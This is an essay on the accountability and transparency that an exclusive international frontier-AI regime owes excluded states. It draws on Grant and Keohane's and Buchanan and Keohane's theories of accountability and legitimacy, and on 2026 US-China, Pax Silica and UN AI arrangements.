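# What an exclusive AI regime owes the states it excludes: accountability and transparency mechanisms

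## What an exclusive AI regime is and who stands outside it

An exclusive regime is a set of international rules that reserves its main rights or decisions for some states but also affects others. The best-known case is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member although only fifteen states sit on it, five of them permanently and with a veto. Supplier groups are a less formal example, in which exporting states agree which sensitive goods to withhold from everybody else. An exclusive AI regime would be an agreement under which a few states may develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while the rest either accept limits or have no say but are affected by the results.

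The case for an exclusive regime is that if frontier AI is dangerous, fewer developers mean fewer chances of disaster, and two or three governments can strike a bargain that nearly two hundred can't. But the excluded states depend on the good conduct of governments they didn't choose and can't remove. People disagree sharply about what those governments owe them in return. Some think the governments owe nothing beyond what they have promised one another. Others think they owe outsiders information, a hearing, or the same limits that outsiders must accept.

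### Who is inside and who is outside

A privileged state is one that the regime allows to hold or do things it denies to others. An excluded state, or outsider, is any state that the regime affects but that lacks those rights. States become outsiders in different ways.

Some excluded states are simply non-members. A country that wants to buy reactor parts or machine tools from members of a supplier group cannot help draft the list of restricted goods or vote on it, even though the list may determine what the country's industry can build.

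Other excluded states belong to the regime but lack its privileges. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states keep weapons that all the other parties have renounced. Members without privileges have one advantage over non-members, because they can base their complaints on a text that the privileged states also signed.

Another kind of outsider is the target of controls, the state whose progress the rules are meant to slow. China is the target of American restrictions on advanced chips. Members can usually explain their rules to a bystander with little risk, but transparency is harder with a target, because a full account of how the controls work and where they fail would help it evade them.

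A state can occupy several of these positions at once. China is the target of the chip controls and, since September 2026, one of only two parties to a planned channel for warnings about AI incidents. Exclusion is therefore always from a particular regime, and it can happen to great powers as well as small states.

### What accountability requires

The usual starting point for what it would mean to hold privileged states to account is Grant and Keohane's (2004) *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, published in the *American Political Science Review* the next year. Grant and Keohane define accountability as a relation in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they haven't. This requires a standard, information about conduct, and a penalty for failure. Both sides must also accept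 the standard and the one party's right to judge the other.

This rules out much of what people loosely call accountability. NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 punished Slobodan Milošević's Serbia, but Grant and Keohane class it as coercion, though his later trial in The Hague does count as accountability. Nineteenth-century governments constantly pressured one another over tariffs, but they had undertaken no obligations beforehand and so had nothing to answer for. Checks and balances are also different, because they prevent an act by requiring someone else's consent, whereas accountability works afterwards. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is a form of accountability. By these tests, a chip embargo doesn't hold anyone to account, however well it works. Transparency, the supply of information about decisions and conduct, isn't enough on its own either, because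 a government could publish everything it does and face no penalty for any of it.

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who has the right to judge a power-holder. In the participation model, the people affected by a decision have that right, on the principle that nobody knows or cares for your interests as well as you do. In the delegation model, it belongs to whoever entrusted the power-holder with power. Inside a democracy these tend to be the same people, because voters both grant power and live under it. Between states they are different groups, and the World Bank is the standard example. Its biggest funders control its executive board, and officials who badly antagonised the US government, such as its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. The delegation model endorses this arrangement, but the Bank also proclaims that it wants to empower the poor, and answering to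 them is different from answering to the US Treasury Secretary.

In the delegation model, the power-holder may be either an agent, who fails whenever he departs from what his principals want, or a trustee, like a judge, who must carry out the duties of an office faithfully even when that displeases the people who appointed him. Excluded states would have delegated nothing to a two-power AI regime, so they would have no claim as principals. But if the two powers announced that they were holding a dangerous technology in trust for everyone, outsiders could at least ask whether they were doing so.

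The participation model lets in too many people. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a seat at OPEC. They also doubt that there is a global public that could participate. In the World Values Survey of the 1990s, which covered 70 countries, only 15 percent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world. I think both points have less force here than in the cases they had in mind.

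 Excluded states number fewer than two hundred, and each already has a government that can speak for it, well or badly.

In *Accountability in World Politics*, Keohane (2006) drew the same contrast between internal accountability, which is owed to those who delegated the power, and external accountability, which is owed to those affected by its use. The World Bank is internally accountable to its rich shareholders, and arguably should also be accountable to poor farmers in developing countries. Keohane argued that when people call an institution unaccountable, they usually mean that it answers to somebody else. He thought external accountability mattered most morally, but admitted that he had no satisfactory remedy for its failures, because they come from differences in power that no academic formula can correct.

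### Seven mechanisms, and how few reach a great power

Grant and Keohane list seven ways in which power-holders in world politics pay for their conduct.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation, on subordinates | The UN Secretary-General disciplines an official |
| Supervisory | States, on an international organisation | Executive boards govern the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
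| Fiscal | Funders, on the body they fund | Governments withhold their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts, on officials or agencies | The International Criminal Court tries a suspect |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lenders refuse to finance a government during a financial crisis |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Charities stop cooperating with one whose information proves unreliable |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | The United States loses goodwill abroad by acting alone |

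Most of these mechanisms work on organisations, or on weak states that need aid. The organisations that draw the loudest complaints, such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, are probably the most accountable, since governments supervise them closely and fund them. For a very powerful democracy like the United States, Grant and Keohane find only two external mechanisms, peer pressure and reputation, and neither did much in their main test. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying legitimacy to its attack on Iraq. The United States went to war anyway, because there was no firm agreement on what counted as legitimate, it had ample force of its own, and foreign criticism didn't turn its public against its leaders.

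Keohane was a little more hopeful two years later. He noted that trade tribunals had begun to make national leaders answer to a body of law, and he thought foreign criticism worked best when it gave arguments to a government's opponents at home. His example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo, where the American public's reaction was muted and the reaction abroad kept attention on the issue. Foreign criticism would do less against a privileged state without a domestic opposition able to use it.

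Grant and Keohane also warn that when officials from different governments work together in networks, as securities regulators and central bankers do, their cooperation can easily turn into collusion against outsiders. These officials can demand information from one another and punish misbehaviour, but the public sees very little of it. The risk of collusion depends on how far the members' interests differ. Two rival AI powers would have plenty of reasons to watch each other, which would reduce that risk somewhat, but they would also share an interest in keeping everyone else behind.

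Companies build most frontier AI, and their shareholders are no substitute for external accountability. Grant and Keohane observe that there is little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at outsiders' expense.

### Six things outsiders might receive

Designers of international regimes have a fairly small stock of devices for giving outsiders some purchase on the privileged states:

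- Public reporting is a duty on members to publish, at set intervals, what they have decided and done.
- A review conference is a periodic meeting at which the parties to a treaty judge how members have carried it out.
- An observer seat is a right to attend meetings, and sometimes to speak, without a vote.
- Independent inspection is checking by a body that does not answer to the inspected state.
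- Dispute settlement is a procedure in which a court or panel hears a complaint against a member and rules on it.
- A contestation right is a guaranteed way for an outsider to challenge a rule or decision and receive a reasoned answer.

Reports, observer seats and inspections contribute to accountability mainly by producing information. Review conferences and contestation rights add an occasion for judgment, though the privileged states may be the judges. Only dispute settlement is likely to carry a formal penalty, and someone must still be willing and able to impose it. A regime could adopt several of these mechanisms and still leave outsiders with no way to impose consequences for a breach.

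### AI arrangements as of December 2026

No treaty yet reserves frontier AI to a few states, though researchers have drafted some that would. Only a handful of partial arrangements exist, most less than a year old.

The closest thing to a two-power arrangement came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. It also calls China's one-page statement light on details. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing, in nearly identical words, an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis*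 (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The arrangement includes only the United States and China. Outsiders know that the two governments have agreed to have a channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of mid-November did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The passages the two governments published about the channel also contain no promise to warn third countries, though an AI incident could reach those countries just as quickly.

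Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in military uses of AI. His account, reported by Reuters and carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is not quite consistent. He spoke at one point of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and at another of no "major military operation" starting without a human. Those are very different commitments, and an outsider relying on the interview can't tell which one the presidents made. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

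Pax Silica is a wider, US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips, and China is its implicit target. Outsiders can read its founding declaration, which neglobal.eu's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full. On November 15, 2026, members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) lists the same ten, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still reported ten on December 3.

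Pax Silica has more members than the ten signatories. Kazakhstan, which joined in June, is not on the list, and neither is the Philippines. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against the alliance over a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

Much of what outsiders have heard about the San Francisco Declaration comes from the US State Department. According to The Hitavada, the department's press release describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and a commitment to protect them together. Bureaucracy Times asks how the signatories will finance and monitor their commitments, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. That question concerns internal accountability, and accountability to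 outsiders is even further from being established.

China objects to the exclusion itself. Its Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that states should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a November commentary by staff reporters at the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that participation in AI governance should not become a privilege that a handful of countries grant. As the target, China has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument would be just as good if Peru made it.

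The United States has also begun to set terms for states that want to belong to both camps. The Associated Press reports in ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) that, according to the State Department, no government can count as a trusted member of Pax Silica if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision of AI. Kazakhstan is the clear test case because it signed up to China's rival organisation about three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Its absence from the San Francisco list may or may not be related to the warning. Here the privileged state is holding others to a standard and threatening them with a penalty, which is the reverse of the accountability outsiders want. The standard is also vague, since the statement doesn't explain how much engagement counts as "substantive" or give governments a procedure for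 disputing the point.

The rival body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) both report 29 founding signatories on July 16, while Asia Times (2026) reports that China forged partnerships with 28 nations, probably the same group without China. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, bringing the total to at least 34.

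On its face, this regime is not exclusive. Before the signing, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, but the United States is not a member. Open membership does not settle who makes the decisions. Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, including AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but not how members vote or whether any of them, China included, must report on its own frontier models.

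In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created two UN bodies that exclude no state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and publishes an annual report summarizing research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all UN member states, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The resolution set its first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may not prescribe policy, and neither body can compel a government or company to disclose anything. The resolution also limits both to non-military AI, so anything Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about weapons is outside their remit.

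## The view that members answer only to one another

On the least demanding view, the members of an exclusive AI regime owe outsiders good results and lawful conduct, but no special procedures. If two governments agree to limit frontier AI, they must run the agreement well enough that the technology doesn't harm everyone else, and they must obey the law that already protects other countries, such as the ban on using force. They needn't publish reports, admit observers or answer complaints from outsiders, because only members may call each other to account.

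Under most treaties, members answer only to one another. When France and Italy agree to dig a tunnel under the Alps, nobody thinks they owe Paraguay a hearing. Paraguay has far more at stake in an AI agreement, so defenders of the view have to show that such an agreement is still enough like the tunnel agreement. They offer four arguments.

### Consent

1. A state has duties under a treaty only if it accepts them.
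2. A state has claims under a treaty only if the parties have granted them.
3. Excluded states haven't accepted the AI agreement, and its parties have granted them nothing.
4. So excluded states have neither duties nor claims under it.

The law of treaties supports this argument. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that isn't a party to it unless that state consents. A legal commentary, *Article 34*, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it isn't absolute.

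Articles 35 and 36 set different tests for duties and rights. A treaty can place a duty on an outsider only if the parties intend it to and the outsider expressly accepts the duty in writing. A right requires the same intention, but the law presumes that the outsider agrees unless it indicates otherwise. The parties can grant a right to one state, a group of states, or all states. The UN Charter, for example, lets a state outside the UN bring a dispute to which it is a party to the Security Council if it accepts the Charter's duty to settle that dispute peacefully.

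Two AI powers could therefore promise every country a warning within an hour of a serious incident, which would give them all a legal right to one. Under Article 37, the two powers could later withdraw that right unless outsiders could establish that the parties had meant it to be irrevocable. On the consent view, the two powers would do no wrong by never making the promise.

But the argument frees outsiders from duties as well as denying them claims, so it gives privileged states less than they probably want. If the United States and China agreed that nobody else should train a model above a certain size, Brazil could train one anyway without breaching their treaty. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders once it becomes customary law, but that normally requires wide acceptance among states, and a country that objects from the start is usually not bound.

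### Speed and secrecy

1. A few countries can solve some urgent problems by themselves.
2. Each extra participant makes agreement slower and leaks more likely.
3. So those few should settle such problems among themselves.

Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, made the best-known case for small groups in his essay *Minilateralism* (2009). He argued that large negotiations had stopped producing results almost two decades earlier, and proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. In a later article for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), he suggested groups such as the ten largest polluters or the twenty largest consumers of endangered fish. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992.

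A recent UN vote on AI supports his view. On November 25, 2026, a General Assembly committee considered a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that even this modest draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and objections from both the United States and the European Union. An assembly this divided over holding discussions is unlikely to agree soon on limits for frontier models.

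Small groups aren't always quick either. Outsiders can't tell whether the silence about how the US-China incident channel will work reflects discretion or delay.

Naím also thought small deals should stay open to any country willing to follow the original group's rules, so that broader agreements could grow from them. A climate pact among big polluters can meet this condition because newcomers accept the same limits as the founders, but if a regime reserves frontier AI for its founders, newcomers would have to give it up while the founders kept it.

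Secrecy is a separate, narrower argument. Governments have good reason not to tell everyone how they detect hidden data centres. But that is a reason to withhold particular facts, not to refuse to hear a complaint about, say, a delayed shipment of medical computers.

*Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, complained that Naím and the bloggers responding to him had "all but ignored" legal questions in the original debate. Naím had shown why a few countries might reach a deal faster, but that doesn't settle what they are allowed to do to other countries once they have it.

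### Clear responsibility

1. An official who answers to one audience can't excuse a failure by pointing to another.
2. Outsiders want different and often incompatible things from an AI regime.
3. So an official who had to answer to all of them would effectively answer to none.

Suppose a joint inspection team finds that an American company has exceeded an agreed limit on computing power. If the team reports to two governments, each knows what to ask and whom to blame. If it also answers to 190 others, some will want the findings published immediately, some will want the details kept secret in case they help imitators, and some will mainly want cheaper access to the company's models. The team can then defend whatever it does by saying that some government wanted it.

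This is a good argument against giving every outsider the power to dismiss the inspectors. It is weaker against giving outsiders an explanation, since the team could explain its decision to Kenya without taking orders from it. The argument also assumes that the members hold one another to account. If both governments would rather overlook a breach, as Grant and Keohane feared officials in closed networks might, the inspectors would be clearly responsible only to governments that don't want to know about it.

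### Benefits without a vote

1. A catastrophe from frontier AI would hurt outsiders along with everyone else.
2. The agreement makes such a catastrophe less likely.
3. Procedures for outsiders would delay or weaken the agreement.
4. So outsiders are better off without those procedures.

The same reasoning supports keeping the number of parties to a superintelligence treaty small, and it can be strong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent a year without an agreement and 1 percent a year with one. If negotiating a role for outsiders takes three extra years, the delay adds roughly three percentage points of risk. If that role then cuts the annual risk only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the lower risk takes about fifteen years to make up for the delay.

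The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Procedures that the members add after signing would cause no delay. They might also make the agreement last longer by giving outsiders a reason to cooperate and less reason to build rival systems, in which case the fastest agreement might not be the safest.

Another difficulty is that an agreement can leave outsiders better off than no agreement would and still treat them worse than it needed to. Two powers might prevent a catastrophe and also use their monopoly to charge everyone else ruinous prices. Defenders can reply that ruinous prices are a bad result and that outsiders have a claim to good ones. But that claim does little for a country that cannot find out what the results are or get anyone to correct them.

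### The American position

The US government rejects global authority over AI, usually on grounds of sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. That year the United States also told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

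Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of this view in a New Delhi speech the following February, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also warned that centralized control in the name of safety could make AI a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks would shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

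This position still allows small groups of states to cooperate. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, opposed global AI standards but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Later that month he told a Pax Silica summit that countries should pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

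President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on September 22. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said that the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks. Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026).

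None of these officials was defending a two-power monopoly, and their principle would make one hard to justify. Kratsios told the Security Council on September 23 that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026). Under that principle, Washington and Beijing should not decide what Indonesians may build.

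The United States also objects when it is the outsider. In his General Assembly speech, Trump urged members of the International Criminal Court to leave it and said he wouldn't let the court try American service members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). The United States never joined the court, and American officials have long argued that a treaty court has no authority over citizens of a country that rejected the treaty. The court's supporters reply that its members could already prosecute foreigners for crimes on their own soil and have delegated that power to the court. Exporting states defend their controls in much the same way.

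### Export controls as the test

The main reply to the consent argument is that consent explains why members are bound, but not why they may impose burdens on countries that never consented. Article 34 deals with legal rights and duties, but a country can lose a great deal from a treaty that gives it no legal duties.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export-control framework that would have let about eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries. India had signed no agreement and broken no rule, yet the caps would have limited what its companies could build. The Trump administration repealed it, and Kratsios, an American official, made an outsider's complaint in New Delhi when he said the framework had put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier".

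Defenders answer that a state may decline to sell what it owns. India had no right to American chips, so a refusal takes nothing from it. If each exporter may refuse separately, they argue, several may agree to refuse together. This is a serious argument, and it is probably enough to defend a single seller whose choice of customers is unpopular.

This view works less well when all the sellers act together. A buyer that one supplier turns away can go to another, but if every supplier acts jointly, the buyer has to accept their terms or go without. For this reason, many countries' competition laws treat a joint boycott more severely than one firm's refusal. International law has no general equivalent, so a joint refusal by exporters may be lawful and still give them a power over outsiders that none of them had alone.

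Earlier promises also limit the right to refuse. World trade rules prohibit most export quotas, with an exception for security. A buyer that relies on those rules is asking the seller to keep a promise, which anyone who holds the consent view has to accept.

Ownership also stops justifying control once the goods are sold. The American restrictions of November 2026 cover chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and those chips may belong to a company in a third country. A buyer who accepts conditions at the time of sale has consented to them, but a seller that adds conditions afterwards is controlling somebody else's property.

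The answer fails completely for threats. If the two AI powers threatened to bomb a third country's data centre or sabotage its power supply unless it stopped training a large model, they would not be withholding anything of their own. The UN Charter forbids threats of force, so the demand for lawful conduct already covers the bombing. Making the third country sign an agreement would not justify the threat, because an agreement obtained by unlawful threats of force is void under Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

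It is less clear whether economic threats invalidate a state's consent. At the conference that produced the Convention, some developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A privileged state could therefore threaten to cut off a small country's trade unless that country agreed to abandon its AI programme, and the resulting signature might well be valid. The consent argument would then count the small country as a willing party.

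### What the view predicts about past regimes

If this view is right, privileged states have changed course mainly because other privileged states pressed them or offered them a bargain. We would expect the nuclear powers to have cut their arsenals when they made deals with one another, regardless of what the other treaty parties said at review conferences, and supplier groups to have slowed the spread of dangerous goods about as well before they began explaining themselves to outsiders as after. We would also expect the Security Council, which claims to act for all UN members, to have worked no better when it opened its proceedings to non-members of the Council.

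If the view is right, outsiders should also have tolerated exclusion when the results were good. It would count against the view if a country benefited from a regime but still abandoned or undermined it because it had no say. It would also count against the view if a great power gave way because an outsider won a ruling against it or forced it to explain itself, when no other privileged state had asked it to give way.

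## The view that outsiders are owed information and reasons

Some people think the members of an exclusive regime owe outsiders more than good results. On this view, members must also give outsiders the information they need to judge the regime, public reasons for its important decisions, and a chance to dispute the standards used to judge it. The view doesn't require members to give outsiders a vote.

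Keohane worked out the best-known version with the philosopher Allen Buchanan. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they asked when bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the Security Council have a right to rule. They argued that an institution has that right only if its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalising disobedience. Other people must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on whether they like a particular rule.

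The reason not to interfere matters most to excluded states. If a two-power AI regime were legitimate, Brazil would have a moral reason not to undermine it even when it disliked a decision. Otherwise, Brazil might still leave the regime alone, but only out of prudence or because it agreed with the decision.

Legitimacy in this sense requires less than justice does. Buchanan and Keohane thought people disagreed too much about justice for it to be the test. They added that refusing to support any unjust institution would be self-defeating, because making the world more just takes working institutions.

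Erman and Furendal (2026) argue in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* that discussions of AI governance have emphasised ethical principles and largely neglected legitimacy. The available tests of legitimacy therefore come mostly from older fields such as trade and lending.

### Why neither consent nor global democracy is enough

Defenders of the consent argument hold that a treaty is legitimate if its parties agreed to it. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments abuse their own citizens and are not legitimate themselves, so their consent cannot make a treaty legitimate. They add that requiring every state to consent would give tyrannies a veto over useful institutions.

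One might still want a consent rule to protect weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, disputes this, partly because some institutions give weak states little or no representation. An exclusive AI regime would be one of those institutions, so Buchanan and Keohane's argument is least convincing in this case.

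Buchanan and Keohane take the consent of democracies more seriously. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. But they don't think this consent is enough. A small democracy that would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization doesn't really choose to join. International officials are also so many steps removed from voters that voters have almost no real influence on them. And democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners, who can't vote them out.

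Global democracy would include the foreigners, but Buchanan and Keohane think it is not feasible. The world has no political structure through which everyone could control these institutions and, as Grant and Keohane also suspected, no global public. A federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones.

### The complex standard

Buchanan and Keohane call their alternative the Complex Standard. It has three parts:

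- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution must meet three substantive criteria. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence (minimal moral acceptability). It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better (comparative benefit). And its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals (institutional integrity).
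- The institution must have "epistemic virtues", which means that it produces reliable information, gets it to the people who need it, and lets outsiders use it to challenge what the institution does and what it is for.

Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to buy food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge to be that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office had followed the UN's own accountability procedures. They also cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the International Monetary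 Fund enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons.

Integrity is a convenient test for outsiders because the members have already set the standard. For instance, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the US-China dialogue on AI would meet by November. Any government can ask whether the dialogue met by then, without claiming a right under the agreement. But members who promise very little will pass the test easily.

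The more of the three substantive criteria an institution satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The philosopher John Rawls called criteria of this kind "counting principles". An institution could fail one or two and still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it seemed able and willing to correct the fault.

### Narrow and broad accountability

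Suppose two AI powers agree to cap the size of the models they train, and each may penalise the other for going over. The two powers can then hold each other to account, and the agreement might work very well. Buchanan and Keohane would call this narrow accountability, because nobody can contest the size of the cap, the choice of the two governments as the only judges, or the choice of their security as the interest to protect. Kenya may think the cap is far too high, or that the agreement should also guarantee poor countries access to medical AI.

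They argue that this isn't enough because the right terms of accountability depend on what the institution is for. You can't say who should judge the World Bank, or by what standard, until you know how much it should do for the world's poor. But people reasonably disagree about what international institutions are for, and the institutions are so new that nobody yet knows some of the answers. If the founders fix the terms for good, they impose their own answer to an open question. So there must be some way to revise the standard, who judges, and whose interests count.

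Narrow transparency serves the judges an institution already recognises. Buchanan and Keohane think a legitimate institution must provide broad transparency, which also serves people who may want to contest that choice of judges.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that even narrow accountability requires more than posting documents on a website. The information must be affordable, properly organised and interpreted, and directed to the people who are supposed to use it, and those people must be motivated to do so. Officials must also publicly justify their more controversial and consequential policies and give critics a chance to respond in time. The two authors suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it.

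### What outside experts contribute

Insiders nearly always know more than outsiders about how an institution works. Buchanan and Keohane therefore rely heavily on what they call external epistemic actors. These are outside people and groups, such as campaign groups, academics or journalists, who gather information about an institution, interpret it and pass it on to influence the institution. Their interests mustn't coincide too closely with the institution's, since part of their job is to check whether its information is reliable.

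These actors can learn something even from a refusal. If a used-car dealer won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, the buyer may reasonably conclude that the car is bad. Similarly, outsiders can easily tell whether an institution refuses to answer questions about its rules, even if they can't tell whether it is breaking those rules. Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent refusal as grounds for presuming that the institution is illegitimate.

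Outsiders also benefit from being scattered. One group might have satellite pictures of a data centre, another might have records of its electricity use, and a third might have talked to a former contractor. None of them knows much, but officials can't tell who has what or when somebody will put it together. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty" and expect it to make officials more careful.

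Outside experts usually can't punish anyone. Buchanan and Keohane leave punishment mainly to national legislatures, which need the experts' information to impose it. An institution's legitimacy therefore depends partly on its surroundings, and an AI agreement that is legitimate in a world full of competent critics could be illegitimate without them.

Buchanan and Keohane admit that openness has costs, such as encouraging negotiators to posture in public. They still want a strong presumption of openness that institutions can rebut, because better public discussion can correct the harm done by too much openness. That argument fails for a technical secret that would help someone build a dangerous model, since discussion can't undo the disclosure, but it holds much better for the reasons behind a policy.

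### A two-power compliance summary

Suppose the United States and China cap the computing power used in any training run and publish a six-page compliance summary every year. Suppose also that the latest summary reports that both countries stayed under the cap, that joint inspectors made forty visits, and that the parties resolved two concerns. Such a summary would meet some of Buchanan and Keohane's demands more easily than others.

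| Demand | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable information | Yes | Anyone can read the summary free of charge. |
| Intelligible form | Partly | The language is plain, but readers get no figures to show how close either country came to the cap. |
| Public reasons | No | The two governments don't explain why they chose this cap or how they resolved the two concerns. |
| Independent check | No | Only the two governments' own inspectors have seen the evidence. |
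| Revisable terms | No | Outsiders have no way to propose a different cap, different judges or different goals. |

Because the joint inspectors come from rival powers, the statement that both countries stayed under the cap is probably more reliable than either government's word alone. But both governments would benefit from a cap set just above their own best models and far above everyone else's, and an outside expert would have a reason to point that out that neither inspector has.

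The two powers could fix most of this without giving anyone a vote or revealing how their models work. They could publish their reasons for the cap, let a few outside specialists examine the inspectors' methods under a secrecy agreement, and invite comments on the cap every two years with a duty to answer the serious ones.

Even then the agreement would fail another part of the standard, because China isn't a democracy and India, Japan and Brazil never consented to the cap. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of illegitimacy would therefore still apply, though defenders could try to rebut it by arguing that the likely alternative is a catastrophe.

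### Is the standard too vague?

The philosopher Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, argues that Buchanan and Keohane leave us "without a clear standard" for judging whether an institution is legitimate. Choe thinks they have described good governance, which is more than legitimacy requires, and that they provide neither impartial review nor a way to enforce their criteria. Karlsson Schaffer adds that Buchanan and Keohane don't fully rank the criteria or say whose benefits count when the interests of states and individuals conflict. They also don't say who decides when people disagree about the terms of accountability.

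The United States could cite Buchanan and Keohane to claim that its AI agreement is legitimate because it prevents disasters, and Brazil could cite them in reply to argue that the agreement is illegitimate because nobody can contest it.

They reply that they never meant to give timeless necessary and sufficient conditions. Buchanan's later work goes further. *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (Maffettone and Ulas, 2019) explains that he came to think people should converge on the criteria for a given institution through a social process, and that philosophers should only help that process along. Maffettone and Ulas broadly agree, but object that he doesn't specify who takes part or within what moral limits. The first omission matters for an exclusive regime, where the dispute is mostly about who takes part.

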